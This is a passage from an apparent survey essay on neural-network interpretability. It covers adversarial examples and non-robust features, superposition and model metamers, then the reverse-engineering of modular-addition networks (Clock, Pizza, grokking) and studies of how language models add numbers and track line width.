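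Nakkiran's replication also weakens the idea that networks generally rely more on the invisible patterns than on visible content. When the standard attack limited the change to each number instead of the total distance, 40.4 per cent of the new network's answers fitted the visible rule and 23.7 per cent were correct. The invisible patterns were still informative, but the network relied on them less than on the visible content.

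Eric Wallace found that a network can also learn something from another network's ordinary mistakes, which suggests that the new network in the relabelling experiment copies the old one's behaviour. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this description, but point out that the copied features would not work on real photographs unless they were informative there. They also agree with Nakkiran that some adversarial examples are bugs, and say they never meant to deny it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights "adversarial bugs".

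### Interference between overlapping features

Two later accounts trace adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents "car", "truck" and "horse" along three directions 120 degrees apart. If a stands for the strength of each feature, reading the layer along the "car" direction gives

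a(car) − ½ a(truck) − ½ a(horse)

Removing faint traces of "horse" from a picture of a truck raises the reading for "car", although horses have nothing to do with the difference between cars and trucks. An attacker can combine many such small changes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. On an artificial task, networks with enough dimensions to keep every class separate resisted all 1,000 attacks. Networks with too few were vulnerable, and the attacks closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps. The account also explains why attacks transfer between separately trained networks. When the training data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, 98 per cent of attacks on one also worked on another, compared with 5 per cent when the data left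 the arrangement free.

The evidence from real pictures is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at. On CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.89 when the network was limited to two dimensions for its ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Overlap between class directions therefore explains little when there are as many dimensions as classes, though features in earlier layers may still overlap. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

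Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy networks, where they could measure it exactly. For the image classifier ResNet18, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few learned features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. At the last stage, adversarial pictures also activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as ordinary pictures.

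Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment worked because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. If they are right, a perturbation that looks like noise could be a mixture of many familiar features rather than one strange feature. They do not test this possible explanation on the relabelled pictures.

### Pictures and sounds that only a network recognises

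An adversarial example looks the same as the original image to a person, but the network classifies the two differently. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite mismatch in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a picture or sound that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at some stage of a network but may seem quite different to a person.

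In Network A from the letters task, for example, the pairs a, a and b, b both produce the activations (0, 0), so they are metamers of each other. This does not suggest an alien representation, because a person doing the task would also answer "same" to both. Feather and colleagues therefore asked people to name the class of each metamer rather than to tell it apart from the original.

To make a metamer, the researchers recorded the activations that a natural picture produced at one stage of a network. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the new image produced nearly the same activations. Every later stage then matched too, and so did the network's answer.

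People chose one of 16 categories for each picture. Across ten standard vision networks, they were less accurate on metamers from later stages. They did little better than chance on metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Feather and colleagues found similar results for two speech-recognition networks, vision networks trained without labels, and networks trained to rely less on texture.

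Adversarial training made the metamers of vision networks easier for people to recognise, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, people often failed to recognise metamers from late stages of the networks. Robustness alone does not seem to explain the improvement, because among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the more robust ones did not have reliably more recognisable metamers.

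Adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks, but when people could not recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Much of the mismatch between networks and people therefore comes from peculiarities of individual networks rather than from a representation that networks share and people lack. Metamers also show only what a network's activations fail to distinguish. The training pictures included nothing like these noisy images, so the loss did not penalise networks for failing to separate them from photographs.

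Some inspection methods can hide this mismatch. Network visualisation tools are often designed to produce smooth images. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smoothness, a network's metamers became easier to recognise, even though the network itself had not changed. Ilyas and colleagues had already warned that making explanations fit human expectations can hide patterns the network relies on.

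### Aligning vision models with human judgements

Researchers have also tried to match vision models to human judgements of similarity. In a common test, people choose the odd one out of three pictures, and researchers check whether distances between a model's activations predict the same choice.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six vision models and finds that those that performed better on tasks were not more interpretable. Interpretability correlated strongly with how closely a model agreed with people about broad similarities of meaning, though six models is a small sample. Training on language may improve this kind of agreement. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space of perceived similarities*, Simkova (2025) collected similarity judgements from 63 people about 100 scenes and their captions. Models trained to map pictures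 onto a language model's representations predicted these judgements better than models trained to name categories.

A network can agree better with people without any change in how it computes its features. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted a transformation of each model's features to human odd-one-out choices. Before the fitting, different models' arrangements of 1,854 pictures typically correlated at between 0.2 and 0.5, and afterwards they were much more alike. The fitting changed the distances between the pictures' representations as well as the final answers. But the transformation acts on features that the network has already computed, so any invisible pattern that contributed to those features before still does.

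Retraining a whole network to match people's similarity judgments could change those steps, but a match would not prove that it had. The evidence that adversarial training changes a network internally is stronger, because it comes from metamers and sparse autoencoders, which are both based on the network's activations.

People's judgements of similarity also depend on context and can be asymmetric, according to evidence cited in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026). For example, someone may judge A to be more like B than B is like A. An ordinary distance between two sets of activations is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce this asymmetry.

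### Whether the invisible patterns are alien

People do not notice non-robust features, but they may still be able to understand them, as they understand ultraviolet light without seeing it. The relabelling experiment shows that photographs of frogs share some pattern too faint to notice, but it doesn't identify the pattern, so it doesn't show whether a person could describe it.

Some of these features may be familiar properties mixed with something else. Goh (2019) constructs one in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* by adding a useless, fragile component to a useful, robust one. Such mixtures cannot explain the relabelling result, because an attack would change only the useless component, and learning from that change would not help a network classify real photographs.

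*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes some non-robust features that respond to small patterns which look meaningless alone but are entangled with the patterns that robust features respond to. The paper argues that these features may be easier to interpret than adversarial perturbations make them look. They plausibly represent known content in an unfamiliar form, as do the mixtures that Gorton and Lewis propose. Other non-robust features respond to artefacts of the dataset that are independent of any robust feature. These are better candidates for distinctions with no human counterpart, but even an artefact may be simple to describe once someone finds its source.

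## A small network that adds with trigonometry

It is hard to say what an image classifier has found, because nobody can list every pattern that separates frogs from dogs in photographs. A network trained to add avoids this difficulty, because researchers know every possible input and every right answer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer trained to add numbers the way hours add on a clock.

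The task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number and keeping the remainder. A 12-hour clock works this way, since five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues divided by 113, so every number lies between 0 and 112. For example, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

### The network and its late success

The network reads three tokens, the two numbers and an equals sign, and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score. Its answer is the one with the highest score. Each number is represented by an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50. The network is a transformer with a single layer, which has 512 neurons and four attention heads that move information between tokens.

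The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network had memorised them but still did badly on the others. Its accuracy barely changed for thousands of passes, then climbed to nearly 100 per cent on the unseen pairs at around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this sudden late generalisation grokking.

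### Adding by turning

The 113 numbers can be spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. At frequency 1, they are in their usual order, each 1/113 of a turn after the last. At frequency k, that step is k/113 of a turn. Because 113 is prime, every frequency from 1 to 112 puts the numbers in the same 113 places, but in a different order. If w = 2πk/113, the number n is at angle wn, and its coordinates are (cos(wn), sin(wn)).

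The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered has four steps:

1. Convert the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Multiply and combine these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. Score each candidate answer c:
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)
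4. Do the same at several frequencies and add up the scores.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which means c is the right answer. Adding a multiple of 113 moves a point through full turns and leaves it where it started, so no step needs to divide by 113.

For 50 + 80 at frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. The angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 38.2 degrees, the angle for 17. The network works only with the cosines and sines of these angles. Step 2 gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528), or about 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees.

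A single frequency barely separates the right answer, 17, from some wrong answers. At frequency 14, eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, so 9 and 25, which are each eight away from 17, sit next to it on the circle. Each scores 0.998, against 1 for 17. At frequency 35, eight steps cover almost two and a half turns, so 9 and 25 sit nearly opposite 17 and score −0.990.

| Candidate answer | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Both | All five of the network's frequencies |
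|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 or 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.008 | 1.40 |
| 1 or 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 1.955 | 2.59 |

The sum of two frequencies is already highest at 17, but it is nearly as high at 1 and 33. The network uses three more frequencies, 41, 42 and 52, which widen the gap. The table gives all five equal weight, but the trained network weights them somewhat unequally. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar process in simpler two-layer networks as majority voting among frequencies.

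Step 2 is difficult for a neural network because it requires multiplication, and a neuron can only add weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Attention can multiply, since it scales each token's vector by a weight that depends on the tokens. In this network, the attention weight on the first number is close to 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Scaling vectors that already contain waves by this weight produces some of the products that step 2 needs. Two of the four heads do this, and the other two mostly strengthen the waves. The neurons also contribute products, but Nanda and colleagues did not explain how replacing negative totals with zero produces them. Most later disagreements concern this step.

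### The evidence for the algorithm

The first clue was that patterns throughout the network repeated at regular intervals. When Nanda and colleagues plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of inputs, they saw waves. They then used a Fourier transform, which calculates how much of each frequency a list of numbers contains. Of the 56 distinct frequencies, the network's starting vectors for the input numbers contained a substantial amount of only six, and later parts of the network used only five of those.

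The researchers next checked the formulas by fitting the one in step 3 to all of the network's scores, about 1.4 million in total, one for every combination of a, b and c. With only five adjustable numbers, one per frequency, the formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a formula that used a single frequency.

A description can fit a network well without capturing what the network relies on, so the researchers also removed parts of the network's scores and activations and measured the loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply. Keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The researchers also found ten directions in the neurons' activations that the output weights use, a cosine and a sine for each frequency.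 Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks.

### What happens before the jump

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. Barez and colleagues define a progress measure as a quantity calculated from a model's internals that tracks a mechanism as it forms and can change before the behaviour does. Nanda and colleagues used two such measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the scores, and it measures how well the trigonometric method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs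 when those frequencies are removed, and it measures how much the network still relies on memory.

For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell and restricted loss stayed high, as one would expect from memorisation. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's accuracy hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the trigonometric method gradually replaced memorisation. The jump in accuracy came only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, while the network lost what it had memorised.

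Training included weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Both methods fit the training pairs equally well, but the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so the penalty kept pushing the network towards it even after the answers on those pairs were right. Without weight decay or another penalty of this kind, the networks never grokked. Barez and colleagues note that treating the two methods as competing circuits also led to successful predictions, such as "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised loses that ability after further training on too little data.

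The useful structure may appear even earlier than Nanda and colleagues found. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines networks without attention, whose input weights look more like square waves than smooth ones. Some of these networks were trained on so many wrong labels that they answered only 0.40 per cent of questions correctly. The researchers extracted the phase of each wave (how far it is shifted) and used the phases to build idealised networks, which answered 95.8 per cent correctly. The researchers supplied the clean wave shapes themselves, so the result shows that the phases were right, but not that the original networks could use them.

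None of this fully explains why gradient descent finds waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training doesn't have to discover Fourier features just because a network can add with them, and that earlier theories tend to assume the Fourier description from the start.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a small change to the architecture can produce a different algorithm. An ordinary one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 59 used the method above, which they call the Clock. They then trained a second network with attention weights that didn't depend on the input, which removed its easiest way to multiply. This network still got every answer right and placed the numbers on circles, but it combined them differently.

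The network's method, called the Pizza, uses the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. This midpoint lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4, 10 + 6 and 9 + 7 all make 4, and the midpoints of these pairs all lie on the line that runs from 2 to 8 through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line is closest to the midpoint. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

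The algebra shows why this needs no multiplication. The midpoint of the points for a and b is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

so it points along half the summed angle, or directly away from it. The network has to double that angle. It can do so approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and neurons can easily compute absolute values. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

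which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. That factor has a visible consequence. The numbers 11 and 5 also make 4 on a clock face, but they sit opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A network using the Pizza should therefore be unsure about pairs that are nearly opposite, while one using the Clock should not.

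Zhong and colleagues found this pattern. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero at particular distances between a and b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4 per cent, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

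The researchers could also set attention anywhere between fixed and normal. As they moved it toward normal, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at settings closer to normal. Some networks appeared to combine the two. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answers by different methods, as networks A and B do on the letters task.

The well-understood networks were a minority of those that learned to add. An appendix to the paper reports that only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. The others used lines, looping three-dimensional curves and other shapes, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

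### The dispute over shuffling

Modular addition is one case of a more general task, combining two actions from a group. A group is a collection of actions that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. For shuffles, the task is to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. For modular addition, the actions are rotations of a circle.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks handle every group in the same general way. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each action a so that multiplying matrices matches combining actions. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the sum of the diagonal entries of

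ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

This sum is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case.

Their evidence resembled that for modular addition. In a network trained on shuffles of five cards, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. Removing the products for one of those sets from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Across seven groups, networks trained from different random starts differed in which sets of matrices they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a family of methods, but that studying one network is not enough to predict which of those methods another will use.

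Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons received only a few distinct input values, and that these values sorted the shuffles into cosets, equal-sized classes such as "all shuffles that move the first card to the fifth place".

Suppose the first of two shuffles moves the card in place 1 to place k, and the second moves the card in place m to place 5. Together they move the card from place 1 to place 5 exactly when k equals m. A neuron can test this without matrices. One input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on k, and the other contributes the negative of the number for m. If the total is not zero, the card does not end up in place 5. Because a neuron outputs zero when the total is negative, a second neuron with the signs reversed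 detects those cases. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards.

Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their own account equally well. They also found that replacing each neuron's cut-off with an absolute value lowered the loss. That makes sense if the neurons test for zero, but the matrix account does not predict it.

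In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had described real properties of the neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. With four cards, for example, the network can represent the four places as the corners of a tetrahedron. Each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. The matrices of Chughtai and colleagues describe this movement, and the cosets of Stander and colleagues record which corner goes where. For five cards, the same construction uses five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

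This account also answered a question that Chughtai and colleagues had left open. Networks learned one set of matrices much more often than another, even though the matrices were the same size and the two sets seemed equally complex. Wu and colleagues showed that the set learned more often needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a mathematical proof that a network must reach some minimum accuracy. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks, while the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them. For roughly half of the networks, their explanation also gave no guarantee, and on inspection many of these did not fit it. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks, even though each has just one hidden layer.

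They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset explanation could not fit, and the results again appeared to support that explanation. An intervention can refute an explanation, but passing the test may be weak support if a wrong explanation would have passed too.

### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the methods networks use for modular addition are versions of a single algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 3, 10, 17 and so on leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, while 10, 23, 36 and so on leave remainder 10 when divided by 13. The only number from 0 to 90 on both lists is 10, so the two remainders are enough to identify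 it.

The theorem requires a modulus that splits into smaller factors, and 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency picks out numbers that sit close together on its circle. In the example of 50 + 80, frequency 14 places 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 side by side, and frequency 35 does the same with 46, 88, 17, 59 and 101. Again, only 17 is on both lists. The real network adds graded scores instead of comparing lists, but the effect is similar.

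They tested the idea on networks with one to four layers, including both Clock and Pizza designs. Once they reordered the numbers to suit each neuron's frequency, most first-layer neurons closely followed a single wave, and Clock and Pizza neurons looked much the same. Replacing first-layer neurons with fitted waves generally left accuracy intact. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and this matched the networks they trained. The theory describes neurons rather than the shape that the numbers form, so it does not depend on finding circles.

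*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesizes that Clock and Pizza networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle, but through different intermediate stages. A pair of angles is a point on the torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and the sum of the two angles is a point on the circle.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different therefore depends on how much detail an explanation needs. The shared description covers more networks and explains why several frequencies are necessary. But someone who wants to predict a network's mistakes needs Zhong and colleagues' more detailed description, because only that one shows that an isolated Pizza circle will fail on opposite numbers.

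Even the broad account has gaps. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned starting vectors use every available frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. Adding a layer or learned starting vectors reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that their account extends to all mathematical groups, but they had evidence only for modular addition and, from Stander and colleagues' work, for shuffling.

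### Why people could read these networks

The task was small enough for researchers to examine every input. Nanda and colleagues could plot a neuron's response to all 12,769 pairs instead of guessing from a few examples that activated it strongly. They had all the weights and could go back to any stage of training. Zhong and colleagues could retrain the network with a different amount of attention and see what changed. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual effort, and Stander and colleagues found their task challenging despite having the same advantages.

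The mathematics also existed already. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, argues that people could decode the modular addition network only because they recognised its Fourier structure. This seems largely right. Anyone might notice that the plots repeat, but explaining how repeating patterns produce a sum takes trigonometry. The waves are known content in an unfamiliar form. Some of the procedures were new, however. Zhong and colleagues knew of no earlier description of the Pizza, and Chughtai and colleagues knew of none for their matrix algorithm, but both teams could describe what they found with familiar mathematics.

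Familiar mathematics can also mislead. Matrices and cosets are both standard in group theory, and each team found real traces of the structure it proposed. Recognising that structure gave each team a hypothesis about the algorithm, but showing what both had missed required a more exact account of how the neurons fit together. Researchers have since found periodic codes for numbers in language models, where they cannot test every input and have no mathematical theory of the whole task to rely on.

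## How language models add numbers and count characters

Language models can also add, although they learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote. When the numbers are small, researchers can still test every input, as they did for modular addition. For example, there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. But the same weights also hold everything else the model has learned, which makes it harder to work out how the model adds.

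### Two routes to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, works out 36 + 59. Most of the model's neurons are polysemantic, so the researchers trained a second network, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's blocks of neurons. The second network has 30 million units, called features. Few of them are active at once, and many respond to one recognisable thing. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the result as a graph.

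The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main paths. One estimates the sum roughly, with a feature for adding "something near 36 to something near 60" activating another for "the sum is near 92". The other computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer. The rough estimate could be off by up to four in either direction without changing the answer.

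The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A unit that only adds up one contribution from each digit could not detect "the sum ends in 5". If its total is positive for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, it must also be positive for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, neither of which ends in 5, because both sets of totals combine the same four contributions. The network therefore needs an intermediate step that detects particular pairs.

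The same table entry is active in text without a plus sign, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. They made this change in the original model, so the result is good evidence that the model uses this step. The evidence for the graph as a whole is weaker, because the graph describes the imitation and has gaps wherever the imitation is inaccurate. The researchers say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

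### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in four openly available models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) during addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They found the components that mattered for arithmetic by patching activations from one problem into another. These components alone preserved 96 per cent of Llama3-8B's performance, measured by the model's score for the right answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

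Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158 and of nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to other properties of the problem, such as the first number being even. Each neuron adds a little to the scores, and the right answer ends up with the highest total.

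Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to rules of this kind, although a match required an overlap of little more than 60 per cent between the problems that activated the neuron and those that fitted the rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen from all the rules relevant to a particular problem, reduced Pythia's accuracy to nearly zero.

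"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. In Pythia, these heuristics developed gradually during training. They already accounted for most of its accuracy when it first became good at arithmetic, with no sign of the sudden change that occurs in small modular addition networks.

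### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 problems, which the models solved with accuracies of 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent. In each model, the vector for a number a largely follows a formula with nine ingredients: a itself, and

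cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first ingredient places the numbers along a straight line. Each period T also places them around a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and the researchers also call a line combined with four circles a helix. Adding two numbers means adding their angles on every circle, as in the Clock method for modular addition.

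| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |

The circle with period 10 gives the last digit exactly. The circle with period 100 gives the approximate size, because neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. The straight line separates numbers such as 95 and 195, which fall at the same point on both circles. This split between exact last digit and approximate size looks much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

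To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and then patched in the vector for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Patching in the helix formula's approximation of that vector instead raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. An approximation that used the nine directions in which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and one made from powers of the number raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not work, so the formula cannot fit just any arrangement of the numbers.

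In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for both numbers to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Formulas based on the helices also described the inputs to the important neurons. When the researchers replaced the real values with values from these formulas, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real values of the same neurons.

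Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the middle layers multiply the cosines and sines. Their claim that GPT-J uses the Clock is therefore based on the inputs and outputs of those layers. The Pizza network showed that different methods can use the same circles. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. They accept that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

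A periodic pattern alone would be even weaker evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models generally have periodic components in their number representations, but that a simple classifier can use these to separate the numbers only with some combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and many of their findings are compatible. The heuristic "raise the scores of answers that end in 5" can also be described as a wave with a period of 10 that has passed a threshold. A neuron that reads the helix can therefore seem to follow a simple rule when someone plots its activation. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly treats the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku as parts of one computation, since each path only constrains the answer.

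The teams disagree about whether the parts are organised enough to count as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the models make mistakes that a robust algorithm would not. Llama3-8B had more relevant neurons on average for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, but those neurons supported the right answer slightly less. A sound algorithm running on imprecise parts would also make mistakes, so these mistakes don't settle the question. The heuristic account covers more kinds of arithmetic. The helix formula did worse than the nine-direction baseline on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

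In Llama-3.1-8B, simple neurons together carry out a general method of addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons, that take part in ordinary sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form clusters, each of which computes the sum on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. When asked what month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

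When the researchers patched the internal state from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. It never answered with a month. Patching in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, made it answer "February".

The model also represents the months on a circle of twelve, where six steps from August would lead to February. A probe can easily find this circle at the word "August". But at the position where the model computes the answer, the circle becomes reliably readable only several layers after the addition. Anyone who found the circle with a probe would probably have guessed, wrongly, that the model adds by stepping around it. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they could change its answers through the number circles alone only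 by enlarging those circles to ten times their normal size.

Longer sums require carrying. A schoolchild starts at the right and carries a whole number to the left. A language model normally writes the leftmost digits first, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits to its right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B handles carries when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

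In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Together they add 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 to the hundreds column. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6. If the model's estimate of this value is slightly noisy, mistakes should be most common when the true value is close to a whole number, and the answer should be off by one. Wen and colleagues observed both patterns. They also found that activations in the last layer changed smoothly as the value rose, although that by itself shows only that the layer contains the information.

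### Knowing when a line is full

Emails, court rulings and computer code often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text must predict where each line will end. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives a sequence of tokens that are not labelled with their lengths.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. To do so, it has to track the number of characters already on the line, the line width, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word.

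The researchers took ordinary prose, wrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged the model's activation vectors for each character count. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the 150 averages. Within those dimensions, the averages lie along a curve that twists somewhat like a helix. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, because one number, the character count, is enough to locate a point on it.

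A curve that bends through several dimensions can store a count by keeping its points apart while their vectors stay similar in length. A straight line would be simpler, but to keep 150 positions far enough apart, the vectors at one end would have to be far longer than those at the other. Transformers handle such differences in length badly, partly because they repeatedly rescale their vectors.

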